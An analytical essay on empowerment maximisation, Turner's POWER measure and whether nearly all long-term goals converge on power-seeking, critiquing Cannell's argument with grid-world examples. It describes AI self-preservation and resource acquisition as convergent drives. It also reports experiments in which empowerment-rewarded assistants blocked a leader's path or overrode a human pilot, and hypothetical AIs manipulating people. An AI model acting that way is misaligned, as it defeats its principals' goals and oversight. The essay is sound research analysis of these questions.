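# Do All Goals Lead to Empowerment? Empowerment Maximisation, Power-Seeking and the Search for a Convergence Theorem

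## Empowerment, power and the claims at issue

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later perceives. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed it as a general-purpose motivation, a quantity that any creature or machine with sensors and actuators could try to increase whatever its circumstances. They pointed to chimpanzees, whose choice of mates widens with rank; to people, who can do more with more money; and to Othello players, who do well to keep many legal moves available. They summarised the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

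The measure has since entered a debate about advanced AI. Researchers who worry about such systems have long argued that machines with very different goals would all try to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If nearly every goal leads to that behaviour, and an empowerment-seeking agent behaves the same way, then one could predict much of what a capable agent will do without knowing its goal. Cannell takes this view in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), which equates power-seeking with empowerment and calls it "instrumentally convergent for nearly all final goals", provided the goals are long-term. That phrase covers several different claims, and distinguishing them requires a precise definition.

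### A small world

An imaginary robot stands on a floor of eleven square cells. Nine form a three-by-three room, and two form a passage leading off the middle of the room's east side.

```
[ ][ ][ ]
[ ][C][D][P][X]
[ ][ ][ ]
```

C marks the centre of the room, D the doorway, P the passage and X the dead end. Each cell is a *state*. At every time step the robot takes one of five *actions*, moving north, south, east or west, or staying put. A move into a wall leaves it where it was. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for each state. A *reward function* represents a goal by assigning a number to each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

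To make "over time" precise, we need to put sooner and later rewards on one scale. The usual way is to choose a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 and multiply any reward *t* steps away by γ to the power *t*. Suppose the north-east corner of the room gives a reward of 1 per step, the dead end gives 2, and the robot starts in the doorway, one move from the corner and two from the dead end. With γ at 0.4, going to the corner and staying there is worth 0.67 and going to the dead end is worth 0.53, so the robot does better in the corner. With γ at 0.9, the totals are 9 and 16.2, so a more patient robot goes to the dead end, the most cramped cell on the floor. A discount rate near 1 gives the robot a long *horizon*, the number of steps ahead that count. In the limit, one can drop discounting and compare the average reward per step over an endless run, which is 1 for the corner and 2 for the dead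 end because travel time no longer matters.

### Options in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 (Belikov, 2026, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*). The *mutual information* between two variables is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. A *channel* is anything that turns an input into an output, perhaps with noise. How much information gets through depends partly on how often the sender uses each input, and the *channel capacity* is the maximum over all possible input frequencies.

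Klyubin and his colleagues cast the agent as both sender and receiver. It sends by acting and receives through its own sensors some steps later. Write $a_t^n$ for a sequence of *n* actions starting at time *t*, and $s_{t+n}$ for the sensor reading afterwards. The *n*-step empowerment is then

$$
\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t^n)} \sum_{a_t^n,\; s_{t+n}} p(s_{t+n}\mid a_t^n)\,p(a_t^n)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s_{t+n}\mid a_t^n)}{\sum_{\hat a} p(s_{t+n}\mid \hat a)\,p(\hat a)}
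$$

The fraction compares how likely a reading is after one sequence of actions with how likely it is across all the sequences the agent might use. If every sequence leads to the same reading, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the agent has no empowerment, however many actions it can choose from. The formula contains no reward function. The maximum at the front is taken over how often the agent *could* use each sequence, so its actual habits do not matter.

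In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive this in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field's first years. Each action sequence has exactly one outcome, so no uncertainty about the outcome remains once the sequence is known. The mutual information therefore equals the uncertainty about the outcome before the sequence is known. This uncertainty is greatest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number.

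Take the robot in the dead end with a one-step horizon. Four of its five actions leave it where it is, and the fifth takes it west into the passage. Two reachable cells make log₂ 2, or 1 bit. From the centre of the room each action leads to a different cell, which makes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. (Klyubin and colleagues found the same two extremes in a maze of a hundred cells.) Longer horizons change the picture:

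| Horizon | Dead end | Passage | Doorway | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 cells, 1.00 bit | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits |
| 2 steps | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 10 cells, 3.32 bits |
| 5 steps | 11 cells, 3.46 bits | 11 cells, 3.46 bits | 11 cells, 3.46 bits | 11 cells, 3.46 bits |

Noise lowers the capacity. Suppose the floor of the dead end is slippery, and one time in ten the robot ends up in the cell it did not choose. It still has two options, but the result is a less reliable sign of the choice, so the capacity drops from 1 bit to about 0.53. If it slips half the time, the capacity is zero. With many actions and outcomes, the calculation is not this simple, and researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which keeps reweighting the action sequences until the mutual information stops rising.

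An *empowerment maximiser* is an agent whose only reward is the empowerment of the states it visits. If its reward is two-step empowerment, the robot in the dead end walks west through the passage and the doorway to the centre and stays there.

### Choices inside the definition

The bottom row of the table shows that empowerment depends heavily on the horizon. Over five steps the robot can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores the same and an empowerment maximiser has no reason to prefer one. Salge and colleagues describe the same flattening in the hundred-cell maze at a horizon of a hundred steps. They call it the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere finds no structure in the world to act on. This is a problem for anyone who expects long horizons to make empowerment a better guide to behaviour. But an empowerment maximiser computes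 the empowerment of a state over one horizon and adds up its rewards over another, and lengthening the second does not flatten the empowerment scores.

Definitions of empowerment also differ in what the agent sends. In Klyubin and colleagues' version, the agent fixes a whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without feedback, which engineers call open-loop control. A closed-loop version lets later actions respond to what the agent observes. Salge and colleagues expected the two versions to differ little in most settings, though they also report a worked example by Philippe Capdepuy in which feedback raised empowerment. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a closed-loop version. Its inputs are "skills", each a complete reactive policy, and it measures a skill's influence at a randomly drawn future moment. The discount rate sets how far off that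 moment tends to be.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an unbounded floor and computed five-step empowerment around it. Without the box, every cell scores log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. If the agent can both push and see the box, cells near it score up to 7.79 bits, because routes that end in the same cell can leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not see it, every cell scores 5.93 bits again, even though only the sensor has changed.

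Later researchers have often measured influence over the state of the world instead of over the sensor reading. One reason, given in Cannell's essay, is that an agent looking into a mirror gets a rich, controllable stream of input but gains hardly any influence over anything else. Someone must still decide which features of the state count, however, and choosing the variables for any empowerment score involves a judgement about what matters. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained an empowerment maximiser in a version of Crafter, a survival game, and computed empowerment only over the agent's inventory. They deliberately left out health, hunger and thirst, because full control over one's health includes the ability to lower it.

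The last choice is whether to measure what an agent could do or what it does. The formula above gives *potential* empowerment. *Effective* empowerment is the information that an agent's actual behaviour transmits to its future states. In an example from Ji, Levine and colleagues, a hiker who stays on a peak with trails on every side has high potential empowerment. Setting off down one trail or another, depending on the day's plan, exercises effective empowerment but gives up the choice of trails at the top. Writers do not always distinguish the two. Belikov notes that potential empowerment is a property of a state, together with the available actions and the way the world responds, so strictly speaking a policy cannot raise a state's empowerment and can only move the agent to states with more of it. From here on, "empowerment" alone means potential empowerment.

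### Two hypotheses and a thesis

Salge and colleagues sorted researchers' hopes for empowerment into explicit hypotheses, two of which matter here. The Behavioural Empowerment Hypothesis is that natural evolution has produced organisms which "in absence of specific goals behave as if they were maximising their empowerment." Its proponents defend a weak form for living things, which requires only that animals behave as if they were maximising empowerment, not that they compute any channel capacity.

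The opening words of that quotation limit the hypothesis to organisms that have nothing in particular to do. Cannell's essay cites it to support a claim about agents with nearly any goal, which the hypothesis does not cover.

The AI Empowerment Hypothesis holds that empowerment gives machines a motivation that needs no task and yet produces behaviour "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour". Salge and colleagues could point to successes at balancing poles and finding the middle of mazes, but they acknowledged that there was not yet a conclusive argument for either hypothesis. They also noted that an empowerment maximiser will not go to the state someone wants it to reach if that state is not itself highly empowered. The robot whose best cell is the dead end is an example.

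Instrumental convergence developed separately, among people thinking about the risks of advanced AI. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he condensed the case for self-protection into an example about chess. A machine with the goal of playing good chess has a reason to stay on, because it can't play when it is turned off.

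The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent means to human ends, yet nobody has a drive to do it.

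Bostrom words his thesis more strongly in some parts of the paper than in others. Before the formal statement, he writes of "almost any" intelligent agent and "almost any" final goal, but in the statement he claims only "many" agents and "a wide range" of goals. He also allows exceptions to his examples. An agent with reliable experts to consult may have little use for more intelligence, and one with no easy way to expand may gain too little from extra resources to justify acquiring them. He adds that convergence lets us predict which intermediate ends an agent will pursue, "not the specific actions" it will take to achieve them. For example, two political parties may both raise money as fast as they can and spend it on opposite campaigns.

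### Three claims

With those pieces in place, the phrase in Cannell's essay comes apart into three claims:

- *Empowerment maximisers seek power.* An agent that cares only about its empowerment will choose actions that lead to states with more power.
- *The convergence claim.* Optimising almost any goal over a long enough horizon produces the behaviour of an empowerment maximiser.
- *The proxy claim.* Maximising empowerment serves almost any goal an agent might later have.

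All of these claims need a qualifier such as "almost". LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and another whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. A single such goal refutes a claim about all goals, and nobody can rule such goals out, so the serious versions are about most goals. What counts as "most" depends on how likely each goal is. Suppose the robot starts in the dead end and there are eleven possible goals, one for each cell, where each goal is to be in that cell as much of the time as possible. West is the best first move for ten of the eleven. Most goals therefore favour leaving if all eleven are equally likely, but most favour staying if nine robots in ten are built to guard the dead end. The probability distribution over possible goals is called the *reward prior*, and a statement about most goals has no definite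 meaning until somebody supplies one or shows that the choice makes no difference. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), whose measure POWER is the main rival to empowerment, accordingly states its results for "most reward functions" and explains carefully what that means.

The same eleven robots show that robots with different goals can make the same first move and still follow different paths. The empowerment maximiser goes west three times and then stays in the centre. Its first move is compatible with ten of the robots' goals, and its first two moves with nine. Six goals are still compatible after the third move, from the doorway into the centre, but only one is compatible with staying there. Someone who watched only the first moves would report near-universal convergence on empowerment, even though ten of the robots end up in ten different cells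 outside the centre.

If "convergence" means agreement on the opening, which is the version the grid supports, then the convergence claim does not imply the proxy claim. An empowerment maximiser left to itself stays in the centre forever, and its long-run average reward is zero on ten of the eleven goals.

The convergence claim would imply the proxy claim on one reading, that the best policy for nearly every goal matches the empowerment maximiser's policy move for move. An empowerment maximiser would then do as well as possible on nearly every goal. But this reading is false whenever goals require finishing in different places. For example, no single path is best both for a robot that should end in one corner and for a robot that should end in the opposite one.

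The proxy claim does not imply the convergence claim either. Suppose the robot has to wait before it is told which cell to go to, with all eleven equally likely. The centre is then the best place to wait, because the other cells are 1.7 moves away on average, compared with 3.4 from the dead end. (Klyubin and colleagues found a similar pattern in their maze, where cells with high empowerment tended to have short average distances to all other cells.) Seeking empowerment is therefore a sensible proxy while the robot waits for a goal. But a robot in the centre that already knows its goal leaves at once in ten cases out of eleven. In this small world, the proxy claim holds if all goals are equally likely and the robot switches to pursuing its goal once it learns what it is, but the convergence claim fails for the path as a whole.

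The claim about power is separate from both the convergence claim and the proxy claim. If "power" just means empowerment, the claim is nearly true by definition, and it implies nothing about agents with other goals or how useful empowerment is to them. If "power" means what people usually fear, control over resources or other people, the claim is factual and depends on which variables are chosen. Suppose someone proved the convergence claim for a measure that counted only the positions of a robot's own wheels. Goal-driven robots would then resemble robots that keep their wheels free to turn, but nothing would follow about resources. The proxy claim doesn't establish the claim about power either, since the centre of the grid is a good place to wait for orders but gives the robot control only over its own location. An agent could also seek power by gaining real control, but if it never used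 that control, it would do little to achieve most goals.

Much of the confusion comes from describing empowerment as independent of goals, which can mean two things. One is that the measure is independent of goals, because one can compute a state's empowerment without a reward function. This is what Salge and colleagues mean when they call empowerment task-independent. The other is that behaviour is independent of goals, so that agents act alike whatever their goals are. The first could be true even if no two agents ever acted alike. In an Othello position, for example, a player has the same number of legal moves whether they want to win or to let a child win, but these goals will sooner or later lead them to choose different moves.

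## Cannell's argument that long-term goals converge on empowerment

Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, reasons that if every long-term goal calls for the same early steps, a machine that serves people does not need a detailed model of what they value. It can make them powerful and let them pursue their own goals. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he also warns that an altruistic machine and a selfish one would start out with much the same plans, so people could hardly tell from a machine's words or deeds which kind they had built.

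### Why patience might make goals agree

Cannell's leading example of a distant goal is reproduction. By his estimate, a human reproduces about a hundred billion neural clock cycles after birth, and no brain could plan that far ahead in detail. But a child can stay alive, learn how its body and surroundings work, and gain some standing with other people, all of which will help it reproduce later. An agent with any other distant goal is in a similar position. Its predictions get worse with every step ahead, so the details of the goal give it little guidance today, whereas death or destitution would ruin almost any plan.

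The argument grows stronger as an agent's planning horizon lengthens, because acquiring power first becomes worthwhile for more and more goals. A month spent acquiring money or knowledge makes sense for an agent that will use them for a century, but not for one that cares only about that month. Cannell concludes that the best plans for nearly all reasonable utility functions (rules that score outcomes, as reward functions do) merge into "a convergent golden path", and that empowerment directly estimates this path. He adds that values change. Nobody knows what they will want in a thousand years, so a careful planner has to prepare for a wide range of possible wants, and he thinks preparing for all of them at once amounts to maximising empowerment.

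Cannell's essay contains no theorem. He calls convergence intuitively obvious and says it has "strong support already", but the support he describes is mostly experimental. Agents rewarded only for empowerment or a related measure have used keys, escaped predators, opened doors and learned to walk. These results show that empowerment maximisers often do things that many goals would also require, whereas the convergence claim is about agents with ordinary goals. Testing it would require training agents on many different goals and checking whether they end up acting like an empowerment maximiser. The closest evidence Cannell cites is a study in which empowerment and related measures explained people's behaviour in video games better than the game's own score did. But people who ignore the score may just be exploring, which Salge and colleagues' hypothesis about organisms without specific goals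 already covers.

When commenters on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay, pressed him, Cannell appealed to "convergence to empowerment theorems" without identifying any. (Turner and colleagues did prove theorems about what most reward functions favour, but for POWER and not for channel capacity.) In the same discussion he sketched what such a theorem would state:

$$
\lim_{\beta\to 1} f\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t P(w_t)\right) \approx f\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t V(w_t)\right)
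$$

Here $w_t$ is the state of the world at time *t*, *V* measures how well that state meets the agent's true goal, *P* measures the agent's power in it, and *f* turns either measure into a plan. The discount rate β plays the same role as γ earlier. The claim is that as an agent becomes more patient, planning for power and planning for its goal converge on the same plan. Cannell first said that this holds for a wide class of goals, but later conceded that it "only holds for some utility functions", giving agents that want to die as an exception. He gave no condition for identifying other exceptions.

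Cannell's claim requires whole plans to coincide, whereas the Bostrom thesis behind it holds only that many agents will pursue some of the same means. Even this weaker thesis is in dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity.

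### Convergence by definition

One can make the formula true by defining *P* as whatever satisfies it. Cannell comes close to this when he writes that empowerment is "by construction" the proxy whose plans converge with those of nearly all reasonable utility functions. In another discussion on the forum, a defender of the idea did define an agent's empowerment as the utility function whose plans are closest to those of every reasonable utility function, so by definition no proxy could do better.

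The single plan closest to all the others might still be far from most of them, and it might have nothing to do with channel capacity. Similarly, if "the national dish" is defined as the dish that comes closest to everybody's tastes, some dish will qualify, but it need not be rice, and people might not like it much. The word "reasonable" also rules out any counterexample if a goal counts as unreasonable whenever its plans diverge from the rest.

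Cannell gives one good reason to doubt that goals converge on channel capacity. Some fairly short strings of characters would, if you typed them into the internet today, give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The empowerment formula takes its maximum over all possible action sequences, so it treats that money as already yours, even though you have no practical way of finding the strings. Cannell suggests counting only the actions that an agent could feasibly work out. This seems right, but it results in a different quantity that somebody still has to define.

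A commenter replying to the essay imagined a worse case, in which a person sits at a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the scrambled output to determine the fate of the universe. Different actions lead to different universes, so the channel capacity is enormous, but the person cannot steer towards anything they want. For most goals, the person would do better with a smaller amount of control that they could understand.

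So we have to define empowerment and goals separately and then compare the plans they produce. In a small enough world, we can do this exactly and leave out the complications about encryption and computing power. Leaving them out favours Cannell's side.

### A hall with nine exits

An agent stands in front of two doors. One leads to a room it can never leave. The other leads to a hall with nine exits, each into another room it can never leave. The agent can also stay in the hall indefinitely. It could therefore spend its time in any of eleven places: the first room, the hall, or one of the nine rooms beyond it.

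A goal assigns each of the eleven places a reward, which the agent collects for each step it spends there. The rewards are independent random numbers, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent knows its goal and where each door leads. Its horizon *n* is the number of steps for which it collects rewards, starting with the first place it enters.

Let *a* be the reward of the first closed room, *h* that of the hall, and *m* the highest of the nine beyond. An agent that takes the closed room collects *na*. An agent that takes the hall collects *h* on the first step and then, for the other *n* − 1 steps, the larger of *h* and *m*, because if it is going to leave it gains nothing by waiting. The hall is therefore the better choice when

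$$
a < \frac{h + (n-1)\max(h,m)}{n}
$$

Since *a* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its chance of falling below a given number in that range equals the number. The share of goals that favour the hall is therefore the average value of the right-hand side. On average *h* is 1/2, and the largest of ten such random numbers is 10/11, which gives

$$
\text{share choosing the hall} = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{10}{11} = \frac{10}{11} - \frac{9}{22n}
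$$

| Horizon | Enter the hall | Enter the hall, then leave by an exit | Enter the hall and stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 50.0% | no time to leave | 50.0% |
| 2 steps | 70.5% | 61.4% | 9.1% |
| 10 steps | 86.8% | 77.7% | 9.1% |
| 100 steps | 90.5% | 81.4% | 9.1% |
| Limit | 90.9% | 81.8% | 9.1% |

(With discounting instead of a fixed horizon, 1 − γ takes the place of 1/*n*, so a discount rate of 0.9 gives the same shares as ten steps.)

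The second column supports Cannell. An agent that will live for one step has no use for exits, so it chooses the hall only if its goal ranks the hall above the first closed room, as half of all goals do. As the agent becomes more patient, the hall becomes the better first move for more goals. The share stays below 100% because one goal in eleven ranks the first closed room above everything else, and no amount of patience changes that. With *k* exits the ceiling is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2), so with a million exits only about one goal in a million would still favour that room. The real world offers far more than nine futures, so a defender of convergence can fairly say that agreement on the first move might be nearly universal there.

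The empowerment maximiser, by comparison, enters the hall and never leaves. From the hall it can reach ten places in one step, counting the hall itself, so the hall scores log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A closed room scores 0. Measuring empowerment over more steps makes no difference, because there are still only ten places to reach.

An agent stays in the hall only if its goal ranks the hall first among all eleven places, which 1/11 of goals do at every horizon of two steps or more. More patient agents are more likely to enter the hall but no more likely to stay. Adding exits widens the gap between entering and staying. With a million exits, nearly every goal leads an agent to enter the hall, but only about one in a million leads it to stay.

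This is a counterexample to the formula Cannell sketched, if *P* is empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it. The plan on the left-hand side is to wait in the hall forever, however close β is to 1. In the limit, ten of the eleven goals have a different plan on the right-hand side. Most of those plans share the first step. With a longer horizon, more goals lead to the same first step, but that step shrinks from half of a two-step plan to a hundredth of a hundred-step plan.

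The rewards also differ sharply. The empowerment maximiser earns 1/2 per step on average, because the hall's reward is a random number like every other place's. It would have done equally well by shutting itself in the first closed room. An agent that pursues its goal from the start ends up in the best of eleven places and earns 11/12 per step in the long run, or about 0.917. A third agent that goes to the hall before it knows its goal, learns the goal there, and then moves to the best place still open to it earns 10/11, or about 0.909. Going to the hall first therefore lowers the long-run reward by only about 0.008 per step, and the third agent earns more than the empowerment maximiser only because it is willing to leave the hall.

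Cannell's argument from changing values has the same limit. An agent unsure of its goal benefits from waiting in the hall, like the robot waiting to be told its cell, provided it eventually learns its goal. An agent that never learns its goal expects 1/2 from every place, so it has no reason to prefer the hall.

An obvious objection is that this world runs out of things to gather after one step. A richer world might have halls that open into larger halls, and agents with very different goals might walk through them together for years. I think this is the best case for taking the convergence claim seriously, since a shared early phase that lasted for decades would matter a great deal to anyone living through it. It also fits a more modest statement elsewhere in the essay, that different agents' plans will look very similar at first and diverge later. But how long the plans stay similar then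 depends on how the world is laid out as well as on the agents' patience, and particularly on whether the things worth gathering early are equally useful for every goal.

### An assistant that does not know the goal

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) had already run a small test of Cannell's practical proposal, a machine that empowers somebody else, in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. They paired a "leader", which pursued its own reward, with an assistant that knew nothing about that reward. They rewarded the assistant according to how much choice the leader had, which they measured in several ways, such as the number of states the leader could reach a certain number of steps ahead. Empowerment measures the same count in a deterministic world, but they computed it from the leader's own policy, which brings their measure closer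 to effective empowerment.

In one grid world the assistant learned to open a door for the leader. In another, the leader's reward lay at the end of a tunnel, and the assistant's behaviour depended on two settings. The look-ahead, which Franzmeyer and colleagues set to 1, 3 or 12 steps, determined how far into the future the assistant counted the leader's options. The assistant's discount rate, 0.1 or 0.7, determined how much weight it gave to the leader's options at later moments. When the look-ahead was short and the discount rate high, the assistant blocked the leader from entering the tunnel, because there are few places to go inside one, and so kept it from its reward. With a long enough look-ahead, the assistant moved aside.

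Cannell attributes this to short planning horizons, which is only partly right. The assistant that blocked the tunnel did measure the leader's options over a short horizon, but it was the more patient of the two. It cared about those options far into the future, which gave it more reason to keep blocking the tunnel.

A long look-ahead may not work in other worlds either. It probably worked here because a leader with twelve steps can walk into a tunnel and out again, so being in the tunnel no longer counts as much of a loss. The same thing happened to the robot on the eleven-cell floor, where every cell scored alike at five steps. If so, the assistant stepped aside because its measure no longer distinguished the tunnel from the open floor, without having learned anything about what the leader wanted. If the tunnel were one-way, like the exits from the hall, no look-ahead would help. However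 many steps are counted, a leader in the hall can reach ten places and a leader in a closed room can reach one, so an assistant that maximised those numbers would guard the exits forever.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried the method in a foraging game and in a game of tag, where the assistant had to protect the leader from pursuers. Overall, the assistants performed about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. Cannell notes that they did better in tag and guesses that rewarding choice gave the assistant more frequent feedback to learn from. Tag also suits the method because being caught both takes away the leader's options and defeats its goal. The results are decent evidence for the proxy claim in worlds of that kind, though the researchers caution that their method does not guarantee altruistic behaviour.

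These results are not evidence for the convergence claim, because the leaders had ordinary goals and nobody checked whether they behaved like empowerment maximisers. Franzmeyer and colleagues assumed convergence, calling their objective "justified by theoretical work on instrumental convergence", so it would be circular for Cannell to use their success to support that assumption.

A commenter on Cannell's essay pointed to a similar failure in an earlier experiment, *Assistance via Empowerment*, in which a co-pilot helped people play a lunar-landing game. When the researchers weighted the pilot's empowerment too heavily, the co-pilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft near the ground has fewer places to go. Cannell replied that the game is too short to show convergence, and that landing safely would also be the best way to stay empowered if fuel were limited, a crash were fatal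 and years of work followed the landing.

Cannell is right about that version of the game, where landing gives the pilot more options later. In a version where landing ends the mission for good, it leaves the pilot no further options, yet the pilot may want to land just as much. If we attribute every such failure to a short horizon without checking which version applies, no experiment could count against the claim.

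### Saving and never spending

The best-known objections concern what an empowering machine would do to the people it served. Charlie Steiner, replying to the essay, compared a person's changing values to water running downhill, which may collect in a nearby pond or join a river to the ocean. The ocean stands for wanting power for its own sake, and Steiner objected that too many rivers lead there. A human being, a sadist and a paperclip-making machine would all end up with the same goal, and nobody could tell afterwards where they had started. He added that an AI which wants only your power would oppose whatever you might want to use it for. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, made the same objection. Such a machine, he argued, would want people to accumulate resources without using them, and would want them to want that too.

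A simple example shows how patience leads to this. Suppose a fund starts at 1 and doubles every year, and its owner can spend it all once for a reward equal to its size. Spending it in year *t* is worth (2γ) to the power *t* today. If γ is below 1/2, the owner should spend at once. If γ is above 1/2, waiting another year is always better, so the owner never spends anything and gets a reward of zero. With a fixed final year, a patient owner saves until then and spends everything. Byrnes drew the same conclusion about AI, arguing that one that always wants people to be powerful later won't want them free to give up power at any point.

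Cannell first replies that empowerment and a person's goals diverge only when horizons are short or discounting is heavy, and that they do not conflict in the long term. The hall is a counterexample, because an agent whose goals lead it to leave the hall does so at every horizon, however long.

His second reply is that designers can handle the short term separately, by having the machine learn people's immediate wants and how heavily they discount the future, and use empowerment for the rest. This is why the essay's title includes "almost". He thinks the gap is small. He grants that eating an expensive meal alone at home gives up power for pleasure, but says that a tourist who pays for a submarine trip is mostly buying a good story, which is a form of social power. One can redescribe a lot of spending this way, but doing so makes the word "empowering" mean less. A more serious problem is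 that the choices that separate one goal from another need not be short-term. Picking an exit from the hall settles every step that follows. To choose well for someone, a machine would need to know which rooms they would be glad to end up in, and that is the detailed model of their values that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

Cannell's third reply works better. It suggests an AI that maximises human empowerment as of a certain date, say 2048, with an objective that ignores what people do with that empowerment in 2049. Byrnes agreed that a machine with that goal would not have this particular problem. In the example, it would bring a person to the hall and then step aside, and the person would earn 10/11 by choosing for themselves. This preserves much of the proposal's appeal, but it gives up the idea that the machine's plan and the person's own plan are the same, and somebody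 has to choose the date.

A deadline does not protect the person in the period before it. Byrnes asked how the formula would distinguish between an AI that spends Monday gathering resources to give a person on Tuesday and one that spends Monday brainwashing the person to be hungrier for power, so that they gather more from Tuesday onwards. Cannell answered that a machine cleverer than people would do better to create the wealth itself, and that any workable measure has to keep track of who the person is, so the AI could not change them too much. Steiner objected that a requirement to preserve identity only limits the search, and that within that limit the AI would still look for the most powerful being that counts as the same person.

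The remaining disagreement is about the values that do not converge. Cannell regards these as the least robust part of what people care about, the most likely to fade as humanity changes, and therefore risky to build into a machine. Byrnes replied that these values also determine whether the far future contains a varied civilisation, or nothing but matter arranged to feel pleasure, or paperclips. One of his examples was friendship, which an empowering AI would have some reason to protect because people with friends they trust generally have more options than people without. But if automated contracts coordinated people better than trust does, the AI would have reason to install the contracts and stop protecting feelings of friendship.

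Steiner compared empowerment to the compressibility of music. Music is more compressible than noise, but a machine that searched for the most compressible sound would not produce music. Similarly, many good things are more empowering than their opposites, but a search for whatever is most empowering would not find them.

Cannell answered that fun, curiosity and the wish for status are largely forms of empowerment, and that competition among our descendants will favour empowerment whatever anyone builds. He expects this to produce a rich and varied society. That is a forecast about which values will survive, but Byrnes was asking which are worth keeping. Convergence cannot show which values are worth keeping, because the steps that nearly all goals share do not depend on which goal an agent has.

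## Turner's POWER as an alternative measure

In the hall with nine exits, an empowerment maximiser and an agent with a goal soon act differently. Someone who still believes in convergence might blame the measure, because empowerment counts everything an agent can influence, whether or not any goal would benefit. A measure based on goals might do better. Turner and colleagues built one, starting from a prominent view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. On this view, money is power because it helps with many goals, and a physically restrained person has little power because most goals are out of reach.

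### Averaging over goals

For a single reward function *R*, the optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that an agent collects from state *s* if it plays perfectly. Drawing *R* at random from a reward prior *D* and averaging gives the average optimal value of the state. This is nearly a measure of power, but it includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can do nothing about. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Take an agent stuck forever in a state whose reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Its average optimal value is 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99, though it has no control in either case. POWER corrects both faults:

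$$
\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]
$$

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the current state's reward. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), and the fraction in front rescales these weights to add up to 1. POWER is therefore an average reward per future step for an agent that acts optimally for whichever goal it is given. The stuck agent scores 1/2 at every discount rate.

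Turner and colleagues work through three states, which I call terminal, tethered and free. In the terminal state the agent can only stay. From the tethered state it can stay or visit a neighbouring state, but it must then come straight back. From the free state it can also stay or visit a neighbour, and it can remain there for as long as it likes. Each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1.

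The terminal state has a POWER of 1/2. The free agent settles in the better of two places, and the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3. The tethered agent can have the better of its two places only on every other step, which is worth 2/3 on average, and on the steps between it is at home, which is worth 1/2. With discounting, this comes to

$$
\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma}{1+\gamma}
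$$

which is 7/12 as γ approaches 1. (An agent that cares only about the next step loses nothing by being tethered, and the formula gives 2/3 when γ is 0.) Empowerment is 0 bits for the terminal state and 1 bit for each of the others, at every horizon, because both agents can always choose between two places to end up. It therefore misses the difference between a neighbour one can visit and a neighbour one can move to.

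Using POWER does not fix Cannell's formula, though. The hall has a POWER of 10/11 and each closed room has a POWER of 1/2, so an agent rewarded for the POWER of the states it visits also enters the hall and never leaves.

Extra options also raise the two measures by different amounts. An agent that can settle in any of *k* places has log₂ *k* bits of empowerment, so doubling the number of places always adds one bit. Its POWER is *k*/(*k* + 1), which rises from 0.50 to 0.67 when one place becomes two but only from 0.91 to 0.95 when ten become twenty. The gains shrink because, under the uniform prior, no place can be worth more than 1. If very large rewards were possible but rare, as in an exponential distribution with a distant cut-off, the best of *k* places would be worth roughly the logarithm of *k*, and each doubling would add a roughly constant amount to POWER, as it does to empowerment.

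### Can empowerment be repaired?

Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon, and they give an example in which the score depends on whether the horizon is odd or even. The same happens with a van that must return to its depot after each trip to one of two towns. Its empowerment is 1 bit at odd horizons and 0 at even ones, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows. The van's POWER, by contrast, approaches 7/12.

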